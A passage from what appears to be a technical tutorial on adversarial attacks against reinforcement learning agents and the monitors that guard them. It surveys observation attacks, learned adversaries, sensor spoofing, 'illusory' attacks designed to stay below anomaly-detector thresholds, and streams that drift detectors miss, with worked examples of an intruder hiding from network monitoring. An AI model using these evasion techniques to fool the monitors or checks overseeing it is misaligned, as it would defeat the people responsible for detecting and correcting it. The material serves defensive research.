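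For most agents the guarantee is very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound improves on this limit only if false readings change the agent's probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Researchers have mainly used it to argue for training policies to respond smoothly, which a later section covers.

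### Attacking each reading separately

The early attacks did not try to solve the attacker's MDP. Huang and colleagues, whose Atari results appeared earlier, took each picture on its own and calculated how a small change in every pixel would affect the agent's choice. They then moved each pixel by the allowed amount in the harmful direction:

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

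Here $L(s)$ is the loss, which is low when the agent strongly prefers its usual action. The attacker chooses the sign of every change, as in the earlier linear classifier example.

Later attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255, a single level of brightness. An undefended agent's score fell from 21 to −21 in the game Pong, the best and worst possible scores, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

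When an agent controls a robot's joints, its actions are continuous, and the attacker needs a way to measure which ones are bad. In a "critic" attack, the attacker uses the agent's own estimate of future reward, if it has one, to find the false reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimate. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no estimate and makes the agent's action as different as possible from its normal one, measured by KL divergence. For the robust Sarsa (RS) attack, the attacker first learns a new estimate of future reward by watching the agent, and trains that estimate not to change sharply when an action changes slightly.

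The choice of attack greatly affects how safe a system appears in testing. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that scores points by walking forward. In the 2020 tests, it scored about 4,620 undisturbed, 4,589 under the critic attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under RS. A tester who used only the critic and MAD attacks would have thought it safe.

### Choosing the moment

Suppose a detector on the company network raises an alert only once, in the hour when an intruder compromises a machine. If the defending program misses one hourly reading a day at random, the chance that it misses the alert is 1 in 24, or about 4%. An attacker who can suppress one reading a day will suppress the one containing the alert, so the compromise stays hidden every time. A log of missing readings would show one gap a day in both cases.

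With the rewards from the first section, permanently hiding an infection lowers the defender's reward by 18.9 points. A fault at a random hour lowers it by $18.9/24 \approx 0.8$ points per infection on average, while a fault at the chosen hour lowers it by the full 18.9. The attacker doesn't have to search for the right hour, because they decide when to break in.

Repeating the alert helps against both random faults and attackers. If the detector raises it for three hours in a row, a single missing reading never hides it, and three random misses in a day hide it only about once in 2,000 times. An attacker must now suppress all three readings, but one who can do so still succeeds every time.

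In many tasks the attacker has to work out which moments matter. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how strongly an agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s_t) = \max_{a}\pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_{a}\pi(a \mid s_t)$$

The attack alters the image only when $c(s_t)$ exceeds a threshold, so that the agent picks its lowest-rated action. In Pong, the agent rates its moves almost equally while the ball is far away, but rates one move far above the others when the ball is about to get past. Averaged over five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the time steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

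A weakness of this measure is that an agent can be very sure of its choice even when the choice matters little. A defender that leaves quiet computers alone 99% of the time, and isolates computers with an alert 99% of the time, has $c = 0.98$ in every hour. To find the hour when a wrong decision would lose the most reward, the attacker would have to compare expected rewards, since a wrong decision about an infected computer loses far more than one about a healthy computer.

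Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that leads the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing, which they call the enchanting attack. It works in a loop:

1. A separate model, trained on video of the game, predicts what the screen will look like after a given series of actions.
2. A planner tries 2,000 random series of actions, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, and samples again around those.
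3. The attacker alters the current picture so that the agent takes the first action in the best plan.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

In three of the five games, the agent reached targets less than 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. The attack did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted poorly. The targets were places the agent had reached by taking random actions, so the result shows that an attacker can steer an agent to places that are easy to reach, but a disaster may be much harder to reach.

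### Learning the whole attack

An attacker can also solve the MDP directly by training a second agent to mislead the first. In the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, now usually called SA-RL, the second agent is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to it. The software trims the change to fit $B(s)$, the victim acts on the result, and the second agent receives the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's internals, but must run the victim for many training episodes.

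In tests, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant scored 5,687 without interference and 5,261 with random noise. The learned attack, limited to the same maximum size as the noise, lowered the score to −872. Older attacks mostly made the robots stop or fall over, but this one could make them run the wrong way.

SA-RL works poorly when the observation is a picture, because the attacker has to choose a value for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which splits the task between a "director" that learns which way to push the victim's action probabilities and an "actor" that calculates the false picture that pushes them furthest in that direction. An Atari picture shrunk to 84 by 84 has 7,056 pixels, but the agent has at most 18 actions, so the director has much less to learn. The paper proves that always pushing as far as the budget allows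 does not weaken the best possible attack. The actor needs access to the victim's internals.

Li and colleagues ran all these attacks on ordinarily trained robots, with these average scores:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
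| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Adversarial shift can do much more damage than accidental shift. Random noise lowered the score on Ant by about 1%, while PA-AD, with the same limit on how much each number could change, lowered it to far below zero.

The table also shows that an attack described as "optimal" may not be the strongest one. Sun and colleagues reported that PA-AD beat earlier attacks everywhere they tried it, but here SA-RL did more damage to two of the four robots, and on Hopper even the older RS attack did slightly better than PA-AD. Both learned methods aim for the strongest possible attack, but each uses a neural network that may have trained badly. If the lowest score a developer finds is 79, the true worst case could therefore be 79 or anything lower.

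### Changing what a picture means

All the attacks described so far add small changes to a true reading. If a pedestrian is standing in front of a self-driving car, the altered picture still contains the pedestrian. Newer defences exploit this by cleaning the altered picture before it reaches the agent. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps.

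In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of generator for an attack called SHIFT. They trained it on undisturbed play to produce the next picture from the previous few pictures and actions. During the attack, they steered each generation step towards pictures that would make the victim choose an action with a low expected reward in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise normal pictures, steered the result back towards normal pictures if it started to look strange.

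The attack has two versions, and in this example both make the agent drive on. SHIFT-O continues from what really happened, and might show the same street without the pedestrian. SHIFT-I continues from the false pictures it has shown so far, so the agent sees a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The researchers tested SHIFT against DP-DQN, a defence that combines diffusion-based cleaning with a cautious policy. In Freeway, an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The defended agent scored 26.8 to 30.8 under older attacks, even when they could change each pixel by 15 levels out of 255, or slightly rotate or shift the whole picture. It scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. In AirSim, a driving simulator, the score was 40.3 without an attack, 18.8 under SHIFT-O and 4.8 under SHIFT-I. These scores are averages over ten runs,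 and some vary widely between runs.

SHIFT can also attack only when the gap in expected reward between the best and worst action is largest. In AirSim, SHIFT-O did about as much damage when it attacked a quarter of the time steps as when it attacked all of them. But in the shooting game Doom, the defended agent still scored 64 under the quarter-rate attack, compared with 75.4 for an undefended agent under no attack and −116 when SHIFT-O attacked on every step. The equivalent figures for SHIFT-I are less alarming than they look, because it keeps replacing the pictures between attacks to maintain its imaginary journey. Its "quarter of the time steps" counts only the ones where it also pushes the agent toward a bad action.

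SHIFT shows that a defence can pass every test that makes small changes to the picture and still fail when the picture's meaning changes. It assumes a very powerful attacker, who knows the victim's policy and defences, has a clean copy of the environment to practise in, sees the true state as it happens and can replace the whole picture in time. The next section discusses whether the victim could notice such pictures.

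### Who can write to a sensor in real time?

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* that attacks on observations are impractical in many real applications because someone must intercept and alter the input before the agent acts on it. The objection is fair, although they are promoting a competing method, which works through the behaviour of other agents. An attacker with enough access to a self-driving car to rewrite its camera feed can probably also send commands to its brakes.

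Intruders on a computer network are in a better position. An intruder with full control of one machine knows its true state, knows when the log entry that would reveal the intrusion will appear, and can edit the log as events happen. They can suppress that entry without computing gradients or knowing the defender's policy. The simple timed omission is therefore probably the most realistic attack in this section for the company.

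Attackers can also send false signals to physical sensors, which accept signals from anyone nearby. A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals. Civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them, so a stronger transmitter can override them, as *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Taylor, 2025) reports a recent surge in this kind of attack, called spoofing, against aircraft. In a more careful version, the attacker first matches the real signals, then slowly overpowers them. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) studies this method on a car's navigation unit and notes that a standard catalogue of attacks rates it as very unlikely, given the skill and equipment it needs, but potentially very harmful.

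Spoofing also gives the abstract set $B(s)$ a physical size. Most defences for single drones ignore false offsets of up to about 10 metres, since ordinary GPS errors can be that large. A drone flying alone can usually cope with such an error, but each drone in a swarm steers by its neighbours' positions, so a small false offset in one may make others collide.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) points out that a GPS spoofer needs no access to the victim's policy. The study tests a drone controlled by reinforcement learning against a constant false offset. In the state-adversarial MDP framework, this adversary is crude because it neither adapts to the drone's situation nor chooses when to attack. It can still cause a large shift of a kind that training against small, calculated changes does not cover.

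Attacks on LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, give the attacker finer control. Someone with a laser can add false points to the scan or make real ones disappear. The first attacks added a few hundred points. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the best attacks can now control 99% of the points across 83 degrees of the view, about 7,000 points, or erase almost everything across 80 degrees. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark built on 195 recorded drives, simulates both adding and removing points, with the attacker either at the roadside or in a vehicle travelling alongside.

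*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) tested attacks on three programs that work out a vehicle's position from LiDAR scans. An earlier method, which adds a motionless false wall, succeeded 22.8% of the time on average. Moving the false points as the vehicle drove raised the average to 87.2%. As in the Atari games, an attack that unfolds over time did much better than a fixed one.

An attack here succeeds if it causes a large enough error in the estimated position, whether or not the vehicle crashes. These programs are not trained agents, though a trained agent might well depend on their output. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes what else must happen for a LiDAR attack that hides an object to cause a collision. The attacker must keep the attack going almost continuously until the vehicle is close to the object, and the vehicle's software must give LiDAR more weight than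 the other sensors. If a camera still shows the object and the software gives the camera enough weight, the vehicle can brake in time.

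## Attacks built to look like normal data

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the network's data look unusual can work well against accidental shift, because nobody is disguising a failing sensor. An attacker, however, can choose false readings to avoid setting off the alarm. The closer the distribution of false readings is to that of normal ones, the harder the attack is to detect.

### How much a monitor can learn from data

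Suppose a healthy computer's log is empty in 10% of hours, and an intruder who deletes entries makes it empty in 40%. An empty hour is then four times as likely under attack, and an hour with entries is only two thirds as likely (0.6/0.9). If the hours are independent, the monitor can multiply these factors. A record with four empty hours out of six is therefore $4^4 \times (2/3)^2 \approx 114$ times as likely under attack as on a healthy computer.

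This calculation is the basis of the likelihood-ratio test. If $P$ is the distribution of normal records and $Q$ the distribution of attacked ones, the monitor raises an alarm when $Q(x)/P(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more attacks. Real monitors usually do worse, because a defender knows $P$ only roughly and $Q$ hardly at all.

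The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the inverse ratio over normal records:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In the example it is about 0.23 per hour. If the intruder also adds enough fake harmless entries to bring the share of empty hours back to 10%, $P$ and $Q$ are identical, every factor is 1 and the divergence is zero. The monitor then can't distinguish attacked computers from healthy ones, however long it runs. If it flags 3% of healthy computers, it will also flag 3% of attacked ones, which is no better than picking computers at random.

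A small divergence makes attacks harder to detect, but not impossible. Pinsker's inequality implies that the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. With a divergence of 0.02 and a 3% false-alarm rate, even the best possible monitor catches at most 13% of attacks. However, divergences add up over independent episodes. After 100 episodes the total is 2, and the inequality no longer sets any limit. To keep the total at 0.02 over 100 episodes, an attacker must keep the divergence in each one to 0.0002, so the attack can change the probability of any event in an episode by at most one percentage point.

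### Why many attacks are easy to notice

The attackers in the previous section choose false readings for the damage they do. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) points out that such readings often make no sense as a sequence. In the simulated task CartPole, for example, an agent balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart left or right. Under attack, the agent sees the cart jump sideways, which a real cart can't do.

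They show that a victim who sees only observations and its own actions has three things to check:

1. Is each observation a state that the system can be in?
2. Does each observation follow from the previous observation and action with the usual probabilities?
3. Do older observations help to predict the next one, once the latest observation and action are known? In an MDP they should not.

The same checks apply to SHIFT's realistic false pictures. If SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago, the sudden disappearance is abnormal even though the new picture may look normal. SHIFT-I continues from its own earlier pictures, so a monitor that sees only those pictures has much less evidence of an attack.

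### Keeping the record believable

An illusory attack makes believability part of the attacker's problem. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the victim's histories of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack strategy $\nu$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

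The state-adversarial MDP limits how far each reading may move from the truth. Franzmeyer and colleagues apply their limit to the whole history instead, which allows very large falsehoods if they are consistent with one another. They leave rewards out of the histories because they assume that a deployed victim has no trustworthy reward signal to check.

The simplest example has a single decision. The victim is in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and each state has a different right action. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. If a wrong action earns nothing, the returns in the example correspond to rewards of 2 for the right action in A and 1/2 in B, since $\frac13 \times 2 + \frac23 \times \frac12 = 1$.

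An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the victim's return to 0, but the victim then observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third. A monitor that checks whether A appears in at least half of 50 rounds will correctly identify whether the attack is happening about 99% of the time.

The illusory attacker reports B whenever the true state is A, and reports A in half of the rounds when the true state is B. The victim so observes A with probability $\frac23 \times \frac12 = \frac13$, the same as without an attack. It acts correctly only in the B rounds that the attacker reports truthfully, so its expected return is $\frac23 \times \frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac16$. The attacker still does five sixths of the possible damage, and no test on the observations can reveal the attack.

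A "perfect" illusory attack achieves the same zero divergence in a longer task. In CartPole it works like this:

1. The pole starts with a slight lean, which is equally likely to be to the left or the right. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting state.
2. The victim moves the cart to correct the lean it observes.
3. The attacker feeds that action into a simulator of the normal task and reports the simulator's next state, whatever the real cart and pole are doing.
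4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, so the victim appears to be balancing the pole while the real one falls.

This depends on the victim already being unsure about the true state. If the task always started in the same state and changed without randomness, only the true history would be believable. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect attack.

They therefore also train attackers by reinforcement learning to do as much damage as possible within the limit. Training penalizes the attacker for divergence and raises the penalty whenever divergence exceeds $\epsilon$. In the one-decision example, where they could calculate the divergence exactly, it stayed close to the limit, and the damage grew with $\epsilon$ until it matched that of the unrestricted attack. Long tasks have far too many possible histories to calculate the divergence exactly, so the attacker has to use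 a rough estimate.

Later studies may use the name "illusory" for an attack with a weaker constraint. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that use camera images, includes an "illusory" attack as a baseline. That baseline's penalty depends on the distance between the false image and a predicted clean one, and a small distance does not guarantee a small divergence. Suppose a sensor's random noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker adds 0.1 to every reading. Each change is small, but the average of 1,000 readings shifts by more than three times its standard deviation. Conversely, a perfect illusory attack can produce readings far from the truth and still have a divergence of zero.

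### How well illusory attacks hide

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four simulated control tasks. Their detector was a small neural network trained on normal episodes to predict the next observation. It flagged an episode if an observation was too far from the prediction, with the threshold set to give about 3% false alarms. The table shows the victim's average score and, in brackets, the share of episodes flagged. SA-RL is the older learned attack from the previous section. Both SA-RL and the learned illusory attack had a budget of 0.2 for changes to the observations, which were scaled so that the largest was 1.

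| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.1%) | 9 (99.7%) | 9 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (97.7%) | −1,170 (4.9%) | −1,205 (3.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (97.1%) | −179 (4.7%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3.4%) | −762 (95.6%) | −158 (3.5%) | 679 (3.2%) |

The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as normal episodes, as the theory predicts. Hiding reduced the damage more in some environments than in others. In CartPole the learned illusory attack did as much damage as SA-RL, but in HalfCheetah it did about a third less. The perfect attack did little harm in Hopper, and the researchers suspect this is because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

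The rare detection of the learned attacks is weaker evidence. These tasks have no randomness after the start, so a detector with an exact model could flag any observation that differed from its prediction. The detector in the experiments predicted imperfectly, so it had to tolerate small differences, and an attack can stay within that tolerance. In the final version of the paper, the researchers switched to a published anomaly detector and got the same pattern, but they had adjusted $\epsilon$ in each task to suit that detector's sensitivity. The experiments show that an attacker who has measured a detector can evade it, but a more accurate detector might still catch the same attack.

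The researchers also showed short videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate students and asked whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. The students marked 81% of SA-RL clips as different, but only 32% of clips with learned illusory attacks and 34% of normal clips. Such a high false-alarm rate on normal clips would make them poor monitors. The study is also weak evidence about trained operators watching a system they know, because it had so few judges and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

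The two defences that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helped mainly against small changes. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the observations to mask the attacker's changes, and adversarial pretraining trains the victim against a learned attacker. The researchers report that, with a budget of 0.05, smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average and pretraining by 10%. With a budget of 0.2, the gains were 15% and 8%.

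The results behind these averages differ widely. In CartPole at the smaller budget, smoothing raised the victim's score under SA-RL from 9 to 123. Under a simpler attack that alters each reading separately, smoothing lowered the score from 485 to 180, probably because the noise did more harm than the attack.

All of this took place in simulation, with an attacker who knew the normal dynamics, saw the true state and could rewrite the victim's observations as they arrived. An intruder is unlikely to have an accurate simulator of a whole company network, including its employees. Replaying old data is much easier. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, as a case where attackers fed harmless-looking recorded data to an industrial control panel.

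### Changes that drift detectors miss

A perfect illusory attack defeats any detector that relies only on the falsified data. Many practical monitors are easier to fool because they discard some of the information in the data. For example, a drift detector typically compares the distribution of recent data with that of older reference data and raises an alarm if they differ. It ignores the order of the data within each set.

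Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out which changing streams get past such a detector. They call these streams drift adversarials. Suppose the data at time $t$ come from a mixture

$$D_t = f(t)\,P + (1 - f(t))\,Q$$

where $P$ might be ordinary network traffic and $Q$ traffic that includes stolen files. The share $f(t)$ can change over time, but the detector sees only its average over each window. If the averages match in every pair of windows the detector compares, it raises no alarm. For a recent window of length $l$, the result depends on the reference data:

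| Reference data | Changes that cause no alarm |
|---|---|
| The window just before the recent one, also of length $l$ | $f$ repeats with period $l$ |
| A fixed initial period | After that period, $f$ repeats with period $l$ and has the same average as in the initial period |
| All data so far, starting from an initial period | $f$ varies during the initial period, then stays constant at that period's average |

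Suppose the company's monitor compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before. If an intruder copies files from 2 to 3 every morning, each window contains one hour of copying, so the two look alike. The monitor could still detect the copying on the first night, when only the recent window contains it. The intruder stays completely hidden only if the copying started before the monitoring did.

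Changing the window length can expose the pattern. A second monitor with 25-hour windows would miss only patterns that repeat every 25 hours. A pattern that evades both monitors must repeat every 24 hours and every 25 hours, and therefore every hour. If the data are hourly totals, no changing pattern can do that. However, the second monitor would need plenty of data to detect the small difference between one and two hours of copying in a 25-hour window.

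Hinder and colleagues tested their theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points. They recorded the smallest p-value each detector found, where a p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance if nothing had changed. When the stream repeated in step with the detector's 100-point window, a fixed reference of 100 points gave values between 0.28 and 0.63 in the middle 80% of runs, too high to raise an alarm. With a reference of 150 points, the value was 0.00. The theory correctly predicted almost all the results.

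The proofs assume unlimited data, and therefore no sampling error, and a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Many practical detectors don't meet the second assumption and miss other kinds of change too. A test that examines one feature at a time misses changes in how features occur together. For example, it would miss large downloads starting to happen during night logins if night logins and large downloads each stayed as common as before. Detectors that look for any change within a single window are not vulnerable to this window-matching trick. Hinder and colleagues caution that drift adversarials may be numerically unstable. They also built their streams directly, without testing whether an attacker could produce them through a real system.

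A defender can use a blind spot on purpose to reduce false alarms. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in water pipes using pressure readings, which vary over the week with people's water use. With one-day windows, their detector kept flagging weekends, while with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak. One-week windows would also help someone who stole water on a weekly schedule. A later section covers attacks on the drift detectors that malware researchers use.

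### Giving the defender something the attacker lacks

If the attacker controls all of the monitor's inputs and can imitate normal data exactly, a better statistical test won't help. The defender needs either knowledge the attacker lacks or evidence the attacker can't change.

A controller can detect replayed readings by secretly adding small random variations to its commands and checking whether the readings respond to them. Readings recorded earlier cannot reflect the new variations. But an attacker who reads each command and simulates its effect, as in a perfect illusory attack, can pass the test.

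Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who must first learn the system by watching it. Their detector uses the agent's own estimates of future reward. Let $\hat{Q}(x,u)$ be the estimate for taking action $u$ in state $x$, and $\hat{V}(x')$ the estimate for the next state $x'$. For a well-trained agent under no attack, the quantity

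$$d = \hat{Q}(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat{V}(x')$$

averages close to zero. If the attacker generates false readings from an inaccurate model, the average can drift away from zero. The detector is guaranteed to work in the long run, with few false alarms, if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar{\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper limit on the error in the agent's estimates, and $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest amount, over all states and actions, by which the attacker's mistakes about the dynamics change the expected reward. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\bar{\epsilon} = 0.1$, those mistakes must change the expected reward by more than 0.28 for every state and action. If the attacker interferes only a quarter of the time, this threshold rises to 1.12.

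The defender can keep this advantage by learning for a time proportional to the attacker's learning time, but the required time also grows with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. This factor is about 9 for $\gamma = 0.4$, the value used in the experiment, and about 4 million for $\gamma = 0.99$. The experiment was a random walk over 11 positions, so it is weak evidence about a company network.

Checking observations against a second, independent source is a more general defense. In the one-decision example, suppose another sensor, which the attacker cannot touch, reports the state correctly 90% of the time. Without an attack, the two sensors disagree in 10% of rounds. The illusory attacker lies in two thirds of rounds, which raises disagreement to $\frac23 \times 0.9 + \frac13 \times 0.1 \approx 63\%$. Each sensor's record still looks normal on its own, but a monitor that compares them can detect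 the attack from the extra disagreements.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether a victim can keep working under attack when some of its observations are protected. They trained a CartPole victim alongside an attacker that could not alter those observations. The victim scored 182 out of a possible 500 when the pole readings were protected, and 16 when only the cart readings were. A victim without this training scored about 10 even with protected pole readings, so the victim also had to learn to use them.

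In the company network, a router that records each computer's traffic could provide the second record. An intruder who controls only a workstation can't delete the router's record of files leaving the building. The second record adds no protection if the intruder also controls the router or produces no traffic.

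## Altered surroundings and hostile opponents

Comparing two independent sensors exposes a false reading because their outputs differ. This does not help if the attacker changes the world itself, since every sensor then reports the change correctly. Stickers on a road sign look the same to every passing camera, and an intruder who behaves oddly on a network leaves an accurate record of that behaviour. These attacks put a system into situations its training did not prepare it for.

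### Stickers on road signs

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers designed the stickers to work across changes in distance, angle and light, because an attacker can't adjust stickers from moment to moment, as they could adjust a false image with access to the camera feed.

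Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea against a toy robot that had learned to drive around a small enclosure without hitting anything. They looked for an altered picture $I'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathrm{CE}\big(\pi(u_{ij}(I')),\, a'\big)$$

Here $a'$ is the action the attacker wants, and the cross-entropy CE is low when the policy $\pi$ is likely to choose it. Each $u_{ij}(I')$ is one version of what the robot might see, containing only a rectangular piece of the altered picture, which may be tilted, brighter or lower in contrast. A picture that does well on the whole sum does not depend on exact placement or lighting.

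The researchers printed a piece of the picture, mounted it near the robot and tried 50 viewing angles. With the print straight ahead, the robot chose the attacker's action 55% of the time when the attack used the policy's internals and 50% when it used only queries. With the print a little to one side, above or below, the rates ranged from 29% to 48%.

### Why fewer attacks work on commercial cars

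Most studies of altered signs test models that researchers trained themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. The attacks succeeded in only 2 of 30 test combinations (6.7%), compared with 51.6% in earlier work. Some attacks were completely reliable against one function of one system but did not carry over to others.

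One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they detect a sign, remember it until the car has passed. Suppose a camera takes 30 useful pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, and stickers hide the sign in 90% of them. A study that measures success per picture would report 90%. But the car misses the sign only if the stickers hide it in all 30 pictures, and if the pictures are independent, the chance of that is $0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$.

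By contrast, memory makes fake signs more effective. If a fake deceives the system in 10% of pictures, and one detection is enough, the car has a $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$ chance of registering it at least once in 30 pictures. Successive pictures resemble each other, so the real probabilities would be less extreme. The calculation still shows that the success rate per picture is a poor guide to what a car will do.

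The attacker also has less control on a road than in a laboratory. Pan and colleagues list camera noise, colours that a printer can't reproduce and errors in mounting the print as obstacles. The attacker usually has to design the attack on a substitute because the car's machine learning model is unknown. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) adds that an altered sign may have to stay in place for a long time, so other road users are likely to notice anything covering it.

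The 6.7% figure is an average over different products, but an attacker can choose which product to target. Someone who wants to cause a crash could buy one model of car, test attacks on it until one works, and use that attack only against the same model. The low average is therefore reassuring about careless or opportunistic attackers, but it is a poor estimate of the risk from a patient one.

### Changing how the world responds

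An attacker can also change what happens after the victim acts, as in the earlier example of a corrupted copy that reinfects each computer the company restores. Pan and colleagues tested this in simulations by letting an attacker change physical quantities by up to 10% of their original values. In TORCS, a driving simulator, these were ten numbers that describe the road's friction and bumps. For two simulated robots, they were the mass and inertia of the body parts (20 numbers for Hopper and 32 for HalfCheetah).

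The attack was targeted. The attacker picked a state $s^*$, such as a car off the road or a robot on its back, and looked for the dynamics $M'$ that would bring the victim closest to it after $t$ steps:

$$M' = \arg\min_{M'} \left\lVert s^* - \mathbb{E}\left[s_t \mid \pi, M'\right] \right\rVert$$

The researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward that grew as the victim got closer to the target $s^*$, and compared it with random search. On Hopper, random search left the victim 1.89 from the target, while the trained attacker left it 0.0017 away. Compared with random search, the trained attacker reduced the distance by only 27% on HalfCheetah and 9% in TORCS, from 25.0 to 22.8.

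Pan and colleagues consider this a more realistic risk than attacks on observations, because the attacker needs no access to the victim's software. That is plausible for a road, since anyone can pour oil on it, but adjusting the mass of every part of a robot would require physical access to the robot. The attacker also needs a simulator to try out different physics, and must then reproduce the chosen values accurately in the real world.

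### Unusual starting layouts

Moving ordinary objects takes less skill. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One agent controlled both cooks. Before the game began, the attacker could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The cooks could have made any of these changes themselves, so every altered kitchen could arise in normal play.

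Playing out every possible combination would take too long, so the attack estimates the damage. Let $e_t$ be the state of the kitchen at step $t$ of a normal game, $a_t^*$ the agent's usual action, and $\hat{e}_0$ the altered starting kitchen. The attacker looks for a high value of

$$J(\hat{e}_0) = \sum_t \frac{\partial \pi(a_t^* \mid e_t)}{\partial e_t}\,(e_0 - \hat{e}_0)$$

which approximates how much the change lowers the probability of the usual actions over the whole game. The formula assumes that the objects stay where the attacker put them. The attack also discards changes that often occur in normal play, since the agent is used to those.

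Averaged over six kitchens, the scores were:

| Training | Standard kitchen | Random changes | Attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with itself | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Playing with varied partners | 393 | 76 | 32 |
| RADIAL, a defence against small changes to the input | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting layouts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), after playing with itself | 418 | 249 | 164 |
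| BAT, after playing with varied partners | 454 | 293 | 194 |

Random changes alone reduced the first agent's score by 88%. By contrast, when attackers altered a simulated robot's readings, random noise of the same size did almost no harm. The noise kept the readings close to those the robot had encountered in training. The kitchen agents, however, had always started in an empty kitchen, so three misplaced onions could put them in an entirely unfamiliar situation, even if nobody intended harm. For such an agent, accidental shift is nearly as dangerous as adversarial shift, and a developer could find the weakness with a few random tests.

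RADIAL, which protects an agent against small changes to each input number, lowered the normal score by a third and helped little. Varying the starting layouts helped much more. An agent that scores nothing has no rewards to learn from. BAT, Wang and Liu's own method, addresses this by first training the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the standard one, then continuing with reinforcement learning in a mixture of standard and altered kitchens. This improved even the standard score.

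The attack only approximates the worst case, so the defended agents may do worse in layouts that nobody has found. In one kitchen, the RADIAL agent scored 51 under attack but only 48 under random changes. The experiments also used a simple two-dimensional game.

A program that defends a company network may have a similar weakness if it was trained on a single simulated network. An ordinary employee account can often create shared folders, start virtual machines or schedule overnight jobs. An intruder could use these permissions to arrange the real network in a way that never appeared in the program's training.

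### Opponents trained against a fixed victim

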